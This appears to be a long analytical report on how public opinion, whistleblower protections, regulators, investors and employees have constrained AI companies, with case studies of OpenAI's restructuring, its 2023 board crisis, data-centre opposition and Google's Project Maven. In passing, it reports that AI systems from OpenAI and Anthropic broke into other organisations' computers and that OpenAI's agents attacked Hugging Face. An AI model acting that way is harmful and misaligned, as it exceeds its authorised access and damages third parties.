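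These laws protect people who disclose information but not those who protest, so they would not cover the roughly 50 employees Google dismissed in 2024 after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its contract with Israel. People with a valid claim also need someone to enforce it. The federal bill would send complaints to the US Department of Labor. In the early months of the pandemic, the department's safety agency opened investigations into only 348 of the 1,744 complaints it received about retaliation related to COVID-19, according to *OSHA Must Protect COVID Whistleblowers Who File Retaliation Complaints*, a report by NELP, an advocacy group for workers.

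California's SB 53 makes retaliation cases easier for employees to win. Once an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. From 2027, the state's attorney general must also publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports employees make under the law.

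## Public opinion of AI and the response of governments

An attorney general or agency that receives a whistleblower's report decides how hard to pursue it. Voters in most US states elect the attorney general, and elected politicians choose most agency heads, so public opinion of AI companies can influence that decision.

### What surveys find

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults in June whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned and 9 per cent more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023, and has barely moved since.

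Expectations about jobs have worsened. In the same survey, 71 per cent thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in August 2024. A smaller share of workers fear for their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of workers told the polling company Gallup they feared technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

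Two other large surveys covered the pace of AI and who should control it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults for Pew. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a joint research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC.

| Question | Survey | Answers |
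|---|---|---|
| Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Pew, February | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% about right, 16% not sure |
| Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | AP-NORC, September | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |
| How confident are you that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly? | Pew, February | 59% had little or no confidence |
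| How confident are you that the US government will regulate AI effectively? | Pew, February | 67% had little or no confidence |
| How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | AP-NORC, September | About 80% extremely or very important |

The wording in the table is abridged. Between these two surveys, AI systems made by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, yet the share who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in both. The comparison is rough, because many people in the Pew survey said they were not sure.

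Answers to survey questions about trust partly reflect who is in office. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54 to 74 per cent, while among Republicans it fell from 70 to 61 per cent. Distrust of companies stayed at 59 per cent overall because a rise among Democrats offset a fall among Republicans.

The question about human control is weak evidence of support for regulation, because it includes no trade-off and few people would call human control unimportant. In a more informative Gallup survey from 2025, 80 per cent of respondents said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Americans therefore seem to want rules, but most doubt that the government can enforce them well.

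### Why worried voters may not vote on AI

Politicians can safely ignore an opinion that doesn't affect how anyone votes. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that the economy, health care and the war in Iran were voters' top priorities for the November 2026 congressional elections. Half of the 1,057 registered voters in that Gallup survey called the economy extremely important to their vote, and half said the same of health care, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, reports that Pew also found the economy to be the top issue. An AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

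In the April edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters. Only 6 per cent picked AI or data centres, compared with 93 per cent who picked inflation and the cost of living.

A November exit poll seems to contradict this, with 56 per cent of voters considering AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. But a voter can call many issues a major factor, while the congressional staff could choose only three. Data centres can also raise electricity bills, so some of these voters may have been thinking about the cost of living. AI probably did become more salient during 2026, but no pollster repeated the same question often enough to measure the increase.

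Even a voter who cares a great deal about AI needs to know which candidate to support. In the AP-NORC survey, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans and 39 per cent neither. In July, 51 per cent of adults told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party's AI policies.

### Three accounts of how opinion reaches officials

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually wins on issues that voters ignore. He studied the rules on company takeovers in countries including France, Germany and Japan, and found that managers generally got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed. A politician wins few votes by mastering a dull technical subject, so politicians tend to rely on companies' expertise and let business people help write the rules. Once the public pays attention, a politician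 can gain votes by opposing companies, and lobbying becomes much less effective.

Officials can also act on an issue that most voters ignore if somebody brings them a complaint. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz made this argument in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), which asked why the US Congress seemed to spend so little time inspecting government agencies. They compared routine inspection to a police patrol, which spends much of its time in places where nothing is wrong. Congress preferred a system more like a fire alarm, in which it gave citizens and interest groups the information and legal rights to raise complaints, then looked into those complaints. This saved legislators time and let them take credit for helping the people who complained.

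In *Billionaire Backlash*, Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue that corporate scandals activate opinions people already hold. A scandal gives people who are vaguely uneasy someone to blame and a reason to pay attention, and it gives politicians who already have a proposal a chance to pass it. It is also a public event in Chwe's sense, because people who learn of it know that others have learned of it too.

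California's privacy law of 2018 fits this account well. Campaigners were already collecting signatures for a ballot measure on privacy when, in March, newspapers revealed that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook stopped funding the opposition to the measure in April. In June the state legislature unanimously passed the law, and in return the campaigners withdrew their measure.

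The three accounts may each be right about different cases, but they imply different things about AI. If Culpepper's first book is right, AI companies should lose mainly on subjects that voters notice. If the fire-alarm account is right, officials should act after specific complaints whether or not voters are interested. If scandals work by activating existing opinions, an incident should make politicians pay more attention without making many more people concerned. Pew's figures have been steady since 2023, which is consistent with the last prediction, but they would also be steady if the incidents had had no effect.

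### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and from 2019 it raised money through a for-profit subsidiary that the non-profit controlled. In December 2024 it announced a plan to end that control. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and the non-profit would keep only shares. Investors wanted the change. The Japanese company SoftBank planned to invest up to $40 billion, but could reduce that to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

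Opponents mostly appealed to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Both can sue to stop a charity from giving up assets it holds for the public. In April 2025 more than 50 California non-profits and other groups petitioned the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter to both officials, *Not for Private Gain*. Twelve former employees also asked to file a brief supporting a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the plan. They argued that OpenAI had cited the non-profit's control of the company to recruit staff.

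On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

The restructuring went ahead on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and kept the power to appoint its directors. The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change, subject to conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A majority of the directors must be independent, and the chair of the foundation's safety committee may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of significant changes to its governance.

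OpenAI conceded the critics' main demand, but it abolished the limits on investors' profits, which the letter's signatories had also wanted to keep.

Pressure from the critics was probably not the only cause of the retreat. Musk's lawsuit threatened a long delay, although a judge had refused in March 2025 to halt the plan before a trial. His February 2025 offer of $97.4 billion for the assets that the non-profit controlled also made it harder for OpenAI to claim that this control was worth little. But there is strong evidence that the attorneys general constrained OpenAI's leaders. They had the power to block the deal, Taylor named them when he announced the retreat, and OpenAI accepted written conditions that it had not proposed in December.

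The critics' influence on the attorneys general is harder to judge, because both had begun asking questions by the end of 2024, months before the open letter. Some early complaints came from OpenAI's competitors, including Meta, which wrote to Bonta in December 2024 urging him to stop the plan. The fire-alarm account still fits this case best, because few voters followed the dispute but a small number of well-informed people complained to officials who already had the power to act.

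### Opposition to data centres

A data centre is a warehouse full of computers that can use as much electricity as a town. Residents who oppose one usually have a more direct way to influence government than people who worry about AI in general, because most data centres need permits from elected county or city officials who live nearby. In a Gallup poll, 7 in 10 Americans said they would oppose a data centre in their area, including 48 per cent who were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

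Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, found that local opposition blocked $18 billion worth of US data center projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted $98 billion worth blocked or delayed in the following three months. The news site Heatmap counted at least 25 projects cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024.

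These sums are what developers said they would spend, and some of the projects might have failed anyway for lack of electricity or finance. A delayed project may still go ahead, and a developer can take a cancelled one to another county. In 2025, for example, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected Project Blue, but its developers kept trying to build it outside the city.

Opposition has also reached places that welcomed the industry. Approvals were paused in August 2026 in Texas, one of the main centres of construction. A pause can have technical causes, such as a queue for grid connections, so it is weaker evidence of public pressure than a council vote after a crowded hearing.

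Companies have begun to offer better terms. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of supplying its data centres, and not to ask for local property tax breaks. A few months earlier it had dropped a project in Caledonia, Wisconsin, because residents objected. Residents had asked for both decisions, and each cost Microsoft more than a statement of values would have, so local opposition very probably constrained the company.

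Culpepper's first account predicts this well, because data centres are the part of the AI industry that voters notice most. Olson's theory also helps explain it, since the costs fall on a few thousand neighbours who can easily meet, while the benefits are spread among users worldwide. But most of these neighbours want the building to go elsewhere, so a developer can satisfy them by finding another site. They may not care what the company does with its models.

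### Who wanted the frontier AI laws

California's first attempt to regulate the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, failed. The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly supported it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

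Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, returned with a weaker bill, SB 53, which drew on a report by experts whom Newsom had appointed. Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires AI companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

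Illinois followed with a frontier AI law of its own in 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

Few ordinary voters campaigned for SB 53. A few legislators and AI safety groups worked for it, and Anthropic joined them shortly before it passed. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so it had little to change, and a company in that position can gain from a law that makes its competitors publish one too. Business groups still opposed the bill, and OpenAI had urged Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead.

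The change from SB 1047 to SB 53 looks like an example of Culpepper's quiet politics. Most voters did not follow the details, and the final law left out what the companies had disliked most. Public opinion may still have mattered, because a governor who knows that most voters want some rules has a reason to sign a bill, even if companies influence what it contains.

Several AI companies had asked Congress to override state AI laws, the national policy many of them wanted most, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on such laws from a budget bill. Child-safety groups, state officials of both parties and musicians worried about AI imitating them had all opposed the ban. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a future president could reverse that order.

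### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, funds that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wanted light national rules, while Public First wanted stricter ones. Public First's donors included Anthropic and Dario Amodei, so the industry was funding both sides. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

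| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

Leading the Future did better on this count largely because it supported many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without its help. Only 5 per cent of the AI funds' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an Intercept analysis. The Intercept article, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), attributes the funds' change of tactics to a backlash in both parties.

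When Leading the Future did take risks, it mostly lost. Its largest risk was in South Carolina, where the Republican senator Darline Graham lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Leading the Future and a closely linked fund had spent $4.8 million on her. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that two Republican House candidates, in Montana and North Carolina, also lost despite more than $500,000 from the network.

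These defeats alone are weak evidence of voters' views on AI, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, and that the losers included some Republicans backed by Public First. A fairer test would compare these candidates with other Republicans in similar districts.

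Miller and colleagues give better evidence that AI had become a useful campaign issue. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, both campaigned on voters' unease about data centres. Candidates with professional advisers are unlikely to have done so if they expected it to lose votes. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

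Leading the Future's best-known success came in June, when Alex Bores, who had written New York's frontier AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. He lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and the network spent $8 million opposing him. Bores told the Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". If he was right, the campaign against him drew public attention to AI, which companies should try to avoid on Culpepper's account.

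The money may have deterred lawmakers from supporting AI safety laws, an effect that election results cannot show. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said the fund wanted to frighten them out of doing so. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might drop a bill without anyone outside her office knowing. However, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

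Leading the Future said it would continue in 2028, although it had lost Greg Brockman's expected second donation. The network reported that it had $34 million in late October.

### The White House accord and the FTC inquiry

The voluntary safety accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, a board committee and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press.

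It gave the companies a way to respond to public concern without accepting a law, as Culpepper would expect. Trump opposed slowing AI down, mainly because he feared China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The AP-NORC survey, which finished the day before the signing, found that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. He may have wanted to reassure the public, but the companies also had to answer for recent security incidents, and some of their leaders had asked for government action.

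A day later, news came that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating AI companies for possible harm to consumers (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) links the investigation to scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. The investigation began in the summer, before OpenAI revealed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, so that scandal cannot have started it, though it may have given the FTC a reason to push harder.

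In mid-October the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency also wanted marketing materials and planned to seek testimony from top executives. Marketing matters because the FTC mainly acts against unfair or deceptive practices. It could have a strong case against a company that told customers its models were safer than it knew them to be, but a much weaker one against a company that described the danger honestly.

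The inquiry had produced no publicly reported finding, settlement or penalty by December 2026. FTC investigations often take more than a year, and many end in a settlement that orders a company to change its practices, with fines only if it later breaks the order. The FTC's chairman also sits on Trump's AI task force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with helping American industry than with regulating it.

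State officials have gone further. The day before the subpoenas became public, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it broke consumer protection laws. If they win, a court can order OpenAI to change its conduct, whatever the White House prefers.

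## OpenAI in November 2023: staff against the board

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and employees helped overturn the decision within five days. The first press reports relied on anonymous sources, and several attributed the dismissal to a dispute over AI safety or a secret research breakthrough. Better evidence emerged when the people involved testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2026, the jury took less than two hours to side with the company, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether Altman had been honest with his directors.

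### What directors and managers had complained of

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI's business at the time. Three of its six members worked for the company: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were the policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora.

McCauley testified that the directors had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior managers, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She had believed in OpenAI's non-profit structure, but it worked only if managers kept the board informed. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* adds that directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. He said he did not benefit from it.

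Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI was releasing ChatGPT without consulting it. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her evidence deserves some caution.

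Sutskever made the most detailed case against Altman. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025, he wanted the board to dismiss Altman and had been considering this for at least a year. He had waited until most directors were not obviously Altman's friends. Three directors left during 2023, which reduced the majority needed from five votes out of nine to four out of six. Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear".

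The testimony changes the early picture of Sutskever and Murati. He had not acted on a sudden impulse, and she had not simply been Altman's ally, since most of the memo's screenshots came from her. The testimony also makes a secret breakthrough a less likely explanation for Altman's removal. Fortune (2026) reports that Toner testified there was no single cause but a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

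Safety came into the dispute mainly as a question of trust. For example, the memo accused Altman of misleading Murati about a colleague's view on the safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever later acknowledged that he knew about this only second-hand. Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and he was not trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

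### From Friday to Tuesday

Sutskever and the three independent directors voted on 16 November to dismiss Altman. They told him by video call at about noon the next day, a Friday, and made Murati interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman. He resigned as president within hours, and three senior researchers then resigned too.

The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, but gave no example. On Saturday an executive told staff in a memo that the board had not acted in response to malfeasance, and described a breakdown in communication. The memo made it harder for staff to understand why the directors had acted so suddenly.

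Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, learned of Altman's dismissal about a minute before the announcement. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors and thought the affair was "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. He worried that employees would leave en masse. California Insider reports that by Saturday he had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company that could employ Altman and his colleagues, partly to keep competitors from recruiting them.

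The directors were also losing the managers they needed to run OpenAI. At one meeting, Murati and other executives told them that the executive team would quit unless they explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Over the weekend, the directors briefly discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever recalled that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic saw practical obstacles.

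On Sunday, negotiations over Altman's return broke down, and the directors appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, as chief executive. Dozens of employees announced they were leaving. Late that night, Nadella said that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

Employees published their letter to the board on Monday 20 November. They demanded that the whole board resign after appointing two new independent directors, and that Altman and Brockman return. Otherwise, the signatories said, they might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them there were jobs for everyone. The letter had about 500 signatures when it became public and more than 700 by evening. The final count was 745 of about 770 employees, or 97 per cent.

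Sutskever signed the letter and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. He explained in court that "had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). The other three of the four remaining directors still had a majority, but they had lost the colleague who knew the company best and had made the case for dismissal.

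Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman of a new board whose other members were the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Staff won their main demand, though not every part of it, because D'Angelo stayed on the board.

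### Why the directors gave way

The directors refused to reinstate Altman on Sunday and agreed to it on Tuesday. The staff letter and Microsoft's announcement came in between, and each made the other more effective. Microsoft's new research group would have been worth little without OpenAI's researchers, and the staff's threat to leave was more believable because they had jobs to go to.

Investors had also been pressing for Altman's return since the weekend. On Saturday, two days before the letter, the technology site The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign. The letter probably decided the outcome, but the board was already under severe pressure when it appeared.

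The directors were unusual targets for a threat because of their own aims, and the independent directors had no financial stake in OpenAI. Executives warned that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. The remark appeared in the staff letter, and Sutskever confirmed it under oath. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that this was definitely not one of them.

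Microsoft's offer undermined that position. If staff had moved there, Altman would have continued similar work with many of the same researchers, but without a non-profit board to supervise him. The directors could have accepted the collapse of OpenAI if it had made AI safer, but they had much less reason to accept it if the work would continue outside their control.

### How 745 people agreed so quickly

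Unlike most discontented groups, OpenAI's staff could see how many others were ready to act. On Saturday, many publicly reposted a message from Altman and added a heart, which showed colleagues and directors who might leave with him. From Sunday night, hundreds posted the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". The letter then had a running count of signatures, and once 500 people had signed, the board could not punish them without dismissing most of the company.

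Leaving had also become unusually safe. After the letter appeared, Microsoft publicly promised a job with matching pay to anyone who needed one, and Salesforce made a similar offer.

Doing nothing, however, could have lost employees a lot of money. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale at risk. If an employee planned to sell shares worth $2 million and thought that Altman's return would raise the chance of the sale from 20 to 90 per cent, his return would increase her expected proceeds by $1.4 million. Even if her signature made his return only 0.1 percentage points more likely, signing would be worth $1,400 to her, and she would give up almost nothing by doing it. Olson's free-rider problem was therefore weak.

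The directors did nothing to counter this. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". Staff heard far more from Altman's side. McCauley said that directors had received reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Her account is second-hand, but the board plainly left room for Altman's supporters to give their own version of events. Even Shear, whom the board had chosen as chief executive, reportedly threatened to resign unless the directors could document their reasons for firing Altman.

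### Why they signed

Loyalty to Altman best explains the first resignations. Brockman and the three researchers resigned on Friday, before anyone had offered them jobs or started collecting signatures. But it cannot explain everyone's actions. Murati had complained that Altman pitted executives against one another and undermined her, yet she still wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his dismissal.

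Murati said she changed sides because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and Sutskever gave a similar reason. Both had an interest in presenting their reversals favourably, but the danger was real. Competitors were recruiting OpenAI's staff, some investors considered writing their stakes down to zero, and more than 100 OpenAI customers reportedly contacted Anthropic.

The evidence that money motivated staff is mostly circumstantial. Staff stood to lose a great deal if the share sale collapsed, and Thrive went ahead with it after Altman returned. Joshua Achiam, a long-serving OpenAI researcher, told the court that his stake was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026), but that was in 2026, after the company's valuation had risen several times over. Sutskever denied worrying about losing his shares, but on his lawyer's instructions he would not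 say what they were worth. He still owned a stake when he testified, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

Some people also signed because their colleagues had. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that some employees had felt pressure to sign and that many did not want to work for Microsoft. Toner said in May 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. In a company of 770, the last few dozen to decide would have known that people could easily notice a missing name.

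These motives are hard to separate because almost everyone signed. Fear of collapse and fear of losing money are especially hard to tell apart, since the shares would have been worth little if OpenAI had failed. Records of when each person signed and how many shares they owned would help, but nobody has published them. Most likely, the first few signed out of loyalty, most signed to save the company and their stake in it, and many of the last signed under social pressure. If so, the 97 per cent figure greatly overstates how many employees thought Altman had done nothing wrong.

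### The case for the board, and against it

OpenAI's employees overruled the board that had formal power over the company, restoring its chief executive and removing most of the directors responsible for supervising him. This matters to anyone relying on staff to restrain a reckless AI company, because they can just as easily protect its leader. Staff may also have to choose sides without the relevant facts. At OpenAI, nearly all of those who signed the letter had never seen Sutskever's memo.

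The case is weaker evidence of what staff can achieve on their own, because OpenAI's employees wanted the same outcome as Microsoft and other investors. If they had demanded that the board dismiss a chief executive whom investors supported, Microsoft would have had no reason to offer them jobs, and a protest might have endangered the share sale instead of saving it.

In the directors' defence, choosing and judging the chief executive was their most important job, and directors cannot supervise someone whose word they no longer trust. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a non-profit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. Musk's lawyers paid him $1,500 an hour, but few governance experts would dispute the principle.

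The directors also had reasons for secrecy. If Altman had learned of their plan, he could have organised his supporters before the vote, as he quickly did afterwards. A full explanation might have exposed Murati as the source of much of the evidence just as she was replacing Altman. Even Toner's remark about destroying the company has some basis in OpenAI's charter, which puts humanity ahead of investors and commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first.

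Critics reply that the directors handled the dismissal badly even if they were right about Altman. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo suggested several people the directors could ask for first-hand accounts, but he had not spoken to most of them and did not recall discussing with other directors whether to contact them. The board also told Microsoft almost nothing and had no plan for keeping staff.

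The law firm WilmerHale later investigated Altman's removal for OpenAI's new board. According to a summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but had not conducted a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the investigation had produced no written report, so outsiders cannot check how the firm reached that conclusion.

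The critics are right that the board handled the dismissal badly. Secrecy before the vote was defensible, but once the board had announced the decision, it needed staff to accept it and gave them no evidence to support it. It could have published a few documented examples of its concerns, or suspended Altman while outside lawyers investigated. It's unclear whether either step would have been enough, because Microsoft's offer and the share sale both favoured his return.

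Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and that governments must regulate AI companies. The events at OpenAI partly support their argument. OpenAI had designed its structure to resist investors, but employees who owned shares had many of the same interests, and the board could not run the company without them.

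### Market Basket in 2014

Employees of Market Basket had restored a dismissed chief executive before, and had sacrificed much more to do it. The family-owned New England supermarket chain had 71 stores and about 25,000 employees. Two cousins, Arthur T. Demoulas and Arthur S. Demoulas, had fought over it for years. In June 2014 a board controlled by Arthur S.'s side of the family dismissed Arthur T. as chief executive. Arthur T. was popular with staff for generous profit-sharing and with customers for low prices.

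On 18 July, office and warehouse workers walked out. Shelves emptied because drivers and warehouse staff stopped delivering fresh food. Thousands of people attended rallies, and customers shopped elsewhere and taped their receipts to Market Basket's windows. The governors of Massachusetts and New Hampshire helped broker a deal. On 27 August, Arthur T.'s side agreed to buy the other side's 50.5 per cent of the company for more than $1.5 billion, and he returned.

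| | OpenAI, 2023 | Market Basket, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| From dismissal to agreed return | Under 5 days | 65 days |
| What participants did | Threatened to resign | Stopped work or stopped shopping |
| Cost to participants | Very little | Eight managers lost their jobs, and many part-time workers lost hours and pay |
| Outside option | A job at Microsoft with matching pay | Jobs at other shops, usually without their seniority or profit-sharing |

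Market Basket's workers gave much stronger evidence of commitment than OpenAI's staff, because they stayed out with no union to pay them and no large company waiting to hire them all. OpenAI's staff never had to act on their threat to leave for Microsoft, so it is unknown how many would have gone.

Customers also mattered far more at Market Basket than at OpenAI. Their public boycott withheld revenue, which made it harder for the owners to wait until the workers ran out of money. OpenAI's customers looked for alternatives privately, which worried investors but gave the directors no sign of whom customers wanted in charge.

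The Market Basket victory did not protect Arthur T. permanently. By 2025 his three sisters owned most of the company, and in September its board dismissed him again. There was no walkout close to the scale of 2014, and the shops stayed open.

### What happened to Altman's opponents

Toner and McCauley left OpenAI's board as part of the settlement. Toner continued to work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and later became its interim executive director. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

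Sutskever and Murati, the two executives who had assembled most of the evidence against Altman, both left OpenAI within a year of his dismissal. Sutskever, who had also lost his board seat, left in May 2024 and founded a competing laboratory, Safe Superintelligence. He testified that he had a "big new vision" that suited a new company better. Murati left in September 2024 and then started her own AI company. Neither said in public that OpenAI had forced them out, so their departures don't prove retaliation.

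Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked their predecessors' safety experience. In late 2024 the company dissolved her team, which had studied the risks of human-level AI, and she then left.

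## Staff campaigns against military contracts, 2018 to 2026

Employees who object to military work seldom have the investor support that OpenAI's staff had in 2023, because they are asking their company to turn down revenue and disappoint a powerful customer. Google's employees first made this request in 2018 and got most of what they wanted. They made it again in 2026, but Google signed a military contract anyway.

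### Project Maven

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017, used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology without announcing it. Many employees learned of this in early 2018 from an internal mailing list, and the news site Gizmodo reported it in March.

By April about 3,000 employees had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the number later passed 4,000. They asked him to cancel the project and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". About a dozen people resigned. Nine engineers refused to build a security feature that Google needed for sensitive government work and could not easily get elsewhere.

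On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles. Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but said it would still work with armed forces on matters such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. In October it withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and also that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications.

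The campaign ended Google's work on Maven, but there is no sign that it changed what the Pentagon did. The project continued, and Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* cites reports that the US military has used Maven for targeting in the Iran war.

### Belfield's explanation

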